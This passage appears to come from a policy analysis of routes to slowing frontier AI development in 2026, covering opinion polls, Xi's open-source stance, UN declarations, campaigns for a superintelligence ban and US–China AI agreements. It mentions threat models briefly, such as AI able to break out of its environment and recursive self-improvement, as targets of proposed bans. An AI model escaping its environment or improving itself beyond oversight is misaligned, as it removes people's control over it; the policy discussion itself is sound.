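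A policy can have much more support in polls than in a referendum, as happened with American gun laws. National polls have long found that around nine in ten Americans favour background checks on all gun buyers. In November 2016, after campaigns about the burden on gun owners, Maine's voters rejected such a law by 52% to 48%, and Nevada's passed one by less than a percentage point. Gun ownership is above average in both states, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

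Several older polls asked about specific proposals. Soon after the 2023 open letter, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about a pause. Gallup asked about safety rules, and the Future of Life Institute, which published that letter, asked about superhuman AI. ControlAI, a campaign group, commissioned the polling company YouGov to ask British adults about a ban.

| Pollster and date | Country | Proposal | Result |
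| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | United States | Pause some kinds of AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | Britain | Ban AI that is smarter than people | 60% for |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | United States | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for, 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules |
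| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | United States | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% for |

Gallup's question comes closest to including a downside, but that downside is slower development, which most Americans would now count as a benefit. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would accept a pause if it meant higher prices, lost jobs in chipmaking or Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. Both the institute and ControlAI campaign for restrictions, so their choice of questions deserves some caution.

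All four polls were taken before the Hugging Face break-in, and support may have grown since. But Britain has not introduced a ban, even though a majority there supported one.

Chinese opinion appears to be much more favourable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and some may be reluctant to criticise a technology that the state promotes. Even so, the survey gives little reason to expect public pressure on Xi to slow AI development.

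Public opinion matters less for the open-weight route, which needs no new law. Few people outside the industry are likely to have firm views about model weights. Public opinion would matter more if a government proposed banning open models, perhaps after criminals used one in a large attack.

### Xi's support for open source

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), the first of his four points was the importance of encouraging open source, collaboration and sharing. He also said that AI must always remain under human control, and urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far.

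Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, interprets Xi's speech as a pitch to developing countries and a criticism of American export controls. The full text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), supports the first part of that interpretation. In it, Xi asks how everyone can benefit from AI "when the divide keeps widening".

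Encouraging companies to share their models is weaker than ordering them to publish their best ones. Alibaba chose this year to stop publishing its best weights and then to resume, which suggests that companies still have a good deal of freedom. The point about human control also gives Beijing a reason to stop a release it considers dangerous.

### The UN calls

On 14 September, two days after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Leaders of several other countries took the danger more seriously at the UN General Assembly the following week.

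*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) includes a summary of the week's events at the UN by the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

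The 22 countries are about a ninth of the UN's members. Their declaration repeats the principle of human control, which Xi had already endorsed and most Americans share. The principle attracts such wide agreement partly because it doesn't require any particular developer to stop training a model.

Aguirre asks governments for more specific measures. He wants them to license AI companies before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, his colleague Brakel (2026) also demands a halt to recursive self-improvement, in response to a joint statement by heads of state.

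Aguirre also wants countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Other governments could do this without permission from Washington or Beijing, and a large enough group of rich countries could cost a closed developer a lot of revenue. But businesses in those countries could replace a banned closed model with an open one they already had. The measure would then add to the pressure on closed developers but do little to control which models people used.

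### Miotti's campaign for a ban

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The piece appeared on the day of the Security Council briefing.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) sets out a longer plan, which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass national laws banning the deliberate development of superintelligence, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Developers would need licences for powerful models. An international agreement would then stop rivalry between countries from undoing these laws.

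Alexander instead advises saving political influence until a small disaster has alarmed the public. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for Miotti, because it was a clear warning and most Americans were worried by September, yet no government stopped frontier training. Alexander could reply that the break-in harmed few ordinary people and that a more damaging attack would have a stronger effect. Miotti's answer is better if the next serious failure might be irreversible.

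The campaign has some support in legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 members of the two British houses of parliament, roughly one in twenty, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's bill. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

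A British ban would have some practical effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the work, and the other leading developers are based elsewhere.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthrough, but says analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

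The governments described even this modest agreement differently. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

During a pause, a country that suspected cheating could use a channel for incidents to ask for an explanation. The September agreement could also become the first step in a phased plan like the one Scher and colleagues suggest, but neither government has said it wants the later steps.

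Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the agreement and reports only that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

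If Bessent's account is right, the agreement limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict training. In the same interview, Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026) also reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

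### Trump after September

Trump's tone softened during the autumn. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But in Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bloomberg quoted Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

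Together, these statements rule out most ways of slowing AI. Trump does not want to slow down while China continues, but he also opposes global rules that would make China slow down too. A direct agreement with Xi might avoid both objections, since Trump has already accepted bilateral talks. But it would have to allow inspections on American soil, and Trump has given no sign of accepting those.

### What each route can rely on

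The open-weight route has more government support than the other two, but for reasons that have little to do with slowing AI. If Xi mainly wants to win users in developing countries and weaken the effect of American export controls, good, cheap models would be enough, even if they were more than three months behind the frontier. Models that far behind would not put much pressure on closed developers. Chinese companies could therefore satisfy Xi by publishing older models and selling access to their best ones.

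Better relations between Washington and Beijing could also make this route less effective. Bessent says attackers are already using Chinese models, so the new dialogue would be an obvious place to ask China to hold back its most capable weights. China might agree in return for better access to chips. That would improve security but relieve the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company can delay its own model without Trump's agreement. Guterres's call for "responsible pacing" and the AP-NORC result make such a decision easier to defend in public. Companies that want to coordinate their delays need legal protection, but the Trump administration has dismissed their request for an exemption from competition law.

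An enforced pause has broad but untested public support in the United States, and neither the US nor the Chinese president has declared support for one. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which would almost certainly require support from both parties. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. China would therefore have reason to worry about giving up chips or frontier research in return for a promise that might last only until the next US election.

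Trump's term ends in January 2029, so American voters cannot choose a president who favours a pause for almost two years. Amodei fears that dangerous swarms of agents could arrive within a year. A pause before then would require Trump to change course, which his softer tone since September makes slightly more plausible.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreement on which AI incidents each side must report, and how quickly, would do more to prepare for a pause than another statement that humans must stay in control.
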